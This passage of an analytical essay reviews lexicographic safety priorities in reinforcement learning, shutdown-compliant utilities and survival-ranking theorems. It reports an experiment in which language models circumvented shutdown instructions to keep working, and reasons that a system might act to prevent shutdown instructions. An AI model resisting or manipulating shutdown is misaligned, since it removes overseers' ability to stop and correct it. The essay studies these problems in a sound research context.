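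The convergence proof for the first family requires either that all discount factors are below 1 or that every policy eventually ends the process, so the safety score can be undiscounted if the process always ends. The tolerance must also be smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions, which usually can't be known in advance. Read literally, this condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the second reward would never affect the choice. Skalse and colleagues presumably mean the smallest nonzero gap.

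They also give a guarantee that holds for any tolerance. If the tolerance is t, the learned policy's score on the first reward ends up at most

t/(1 − γ)

below the best possible. With a tolerance of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.1. If a catastrophe scores −1, the discounted chance of catastrophe could then be as much as 10 percentage points higher than necessary. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, the value that the two-number theorem requires. Each step may add a risk too small to notice, and these risks can accumulate, just as they did for the regulator who approved ten chemicals one at a time.

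In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues compared their methods with three existing ones for constrained problems:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart without leaving a safe area | All three new methods learned fairly safe policies, and one of them earned the most reward of the safer methods |
| Crossing a grid with unsafe squares | One new method was the safest of all but earned no reward, while the other two earned the most reward at about the same safety as two existing methods |
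| Driving through a busy junction | Every method crashed about as often as a program that acts at random, but still learned to earn more reward |

Skalse and colleagues describe the last result as failing gracefully, because a program that can't improve its first objective still improves its second. A lexicographic rule requires this when safety really is tied. But here the program may have failed to learn how to drive more safely, and someone who puts safety first would not be much reassured by a car that reaches its destination more often but crashes just as often.

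The methods don't guarantee safety during learning either. The proof for the first family requires the program to try every action, including the dangerous ones, infinitely often in every state. This is harmless in a simulation but impossible when a catastrophe is irreversible.

Later work extended these methods. Tercan and Prabhu proposed another way of adjusting the policy directly, using a projection algorithm. *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for processes with a linear structure and proves a bound on its regret, the shortfall from the best possible strategy. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies the same order of priority to offline learning, in which a program learns from recorded data without having to try dangerous actions itself.

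Other researchers keep a single reward and look for a large enough penalty. A finite process has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, so, as with any finite menu, a large enough undiscounted penalty leads to the same choice among them as a strict priority. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the penalty using two properties of the environment, its controllability and its diameter, so that the best policy should minimise the chance of reaching an unsafe state. Their method requires some prior knowledge of the environment, while the two-number ranking applies to any environment.

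### Shutdown instructions

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use a lexicographic ranking for a different kind of priority. They want an AI system to shut down when a person tells it to, to keep running otherwise, and to do its tasks well.

They cite an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models three tasks and warned them that they would be shut down when they started the next task. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around the shutdown instruction and kept working.

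Benavoli and colleagues first assume that preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task, and that preferences about the task don't depend on shutdown. The utility is then a sum of two parts, one for shutdown and one for the task. The system needs a bonus B for doing whatever the person has asked, because a fixed preference for running or for shutting down would make it resist one of the two instructions. Following the instruction has utility B + v(x) and ignoring it has utility v(x), where v(x) is the value of the task result x.

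Suppose each task is worth between 0 and 1. For a single task, any bonus above 1 is enough. But if ignoring a shutdown instruction lets the system complete k more tasks, it can gain up to k, so the bonus has to exceed k. A bonus of 10 is enough for five tasks but may be too small for twenty. If nobody knows how many tasks there will be, no finite bonus is certain to be enough.

An infinite bonus has the same defect as an infinite penalty. Since ∞ + v(x) = ∞ + v(y), the system could no longer prefer a good task result to a bad one while following instructions. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a pair of numbers:

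- (1, v(x)) for following the instruction;
- (0, v(x)) for ignoring it.

If there are several tasks, the second number is the sum of their values. Completing more tasks can then never make up for ignoring an instruction, and the system still prefers better results when it complies. They recommend building the first number into the system and learning only the second from people's choices, because the choices may contain too few examples to show that compliance comes first.

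Benavoli and colleagues also warn against extending the method to vague prohibitions. "Do not kill" could go at the top of the order, but driving always has some chance of killing someone, so a system that took the rule literally might refuse to fetch a coffee by car. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects. For example, a qualified pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off. They think strict priorities could also work in less clear cases if similar arrangements exist.

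Shutdown is easier to handle than a prohibition on killing, partly because compliance is certain in the model. In practice, a shutdown mechanism may fail. If the first number becomes the probability of complying, the system should give up any amount of useful work to raise that probability by one in a billion, so it might spend all its time testing the shutdown switch.

The model also assumes that the system can't influence the person's instruction. If the system can influence it beforehand, it can score 1 on compliance whether the person asks it to shut down or to continue. The ranking then depends on the second number, which is higher for continuing if that lets the system complete more tasks. The system would therefore have a reason to prevent a shutdown instruction, though not to disobey one. Benavoli and colleagues don't model choices over time, but they mention Elliott Thornley's related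 concern that a system might accept a loss now to manipulate the shutdown button later.

### Can the priority of survival be derived?

All these results assume that safety comes first. In *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, Kirk (2026) claims to derive that priority from more basic conditions. Kirk considers games, such as a bank run, in which failure is permanent and ends the game. A strategy's survival profile is the list of its chances of surviving past step 1, past step 2 and so on. Kirk ranks strategies by comparing their survival profiles lexicographically and uses the expected payoff given survival only to break ties.

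Kirk's rule differs from the two-number ranking, which uses only the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose one treatment has no risk of death this month and a 50% risk next month, while another has a 1% risk this month and none afterwards. Kirk's rule ranks the first treatment higher because the patient is more likely to survive this month, while the two-number ranking puts the second higher because its total risk is lower. One advantage of Kirk's rule is that it can still compare policies when failure is certain in the long run.

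The same example contradicts one of Kirk's theorems. Kirk weights the loss of survival chances at step n by 2⁻ⁿ, adds up the weighted losses, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the total from the expected payoff. According to the theorem, the equilibria of the game approach equilibria under Kirk's ranking as the penalty grows. But the total loss is 0.25 for the treatment with the 50% risk and 0.01 for the other, so a single player with a large enough penalty chooses the treatment that is last in Kirk's ranking.

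For the derivation itself, Kirk assumes three conditions:

- Failure-completion invariance: the payoffs assigned to histories that end in failure don't affect the ranking.
- Survival locality: two strategies are equally good if both have some chance of surviving for ever and, given that they survive, they lead to the same histories with the same probabilities.
- Local expected-utility coherence: among strategies with the same survival profile and some chance of surviving for ever, the ranking follows the expected payoff given survival.

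Survival locality is inconsistent with ranking strategies by their chance of survival. Suppose one patient chooses physiotherapy for certain. Another tosses a coin and takes physiotherapy if it lands heads, or a treatment that is certain to kill her if it lands tails. If they survive, both have had physiotherapy, so the same things happen to them with the same probabilities. Survival locality therefore makes the two strategies equally good, although the first gives twice the chance of survival. Kirk's ranking puts the first strategy above the second, so it violates one of the conditions that are supposed to imply it.

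The three conditions also allow a ranking that ignores the chance of survival almost completely. The patient could satisfy all three by ranking strategies only by their expected payoff given survival. The patient would then rank an operation that kills 99% of patients and cures the rest above physiotherapy, because full recovery is better than partial relief. Kirk's theorem shows only that some function of the time of failure takes priority, and that function could give every strategy the same value.

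We could weaken survival locality so that it applies only to strategies with the same survival profile. This removes the contradiction, but a finite penalty then satisfies all three conditions too. If α is the chance of surviving for ever and U is the expected payoff given survival, the patient can rank strategies by

αU − (1 − α)L

for any fixed L. Payoffs in histories that end in failure don't affect this number, and strategies with the same survival profile have the same α, so U determines their order. Yet this patient accepts a small enough risk of death for a better knee.

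Kirk has another theorem that does give survival priority, but it lists that priority among its assumptions.
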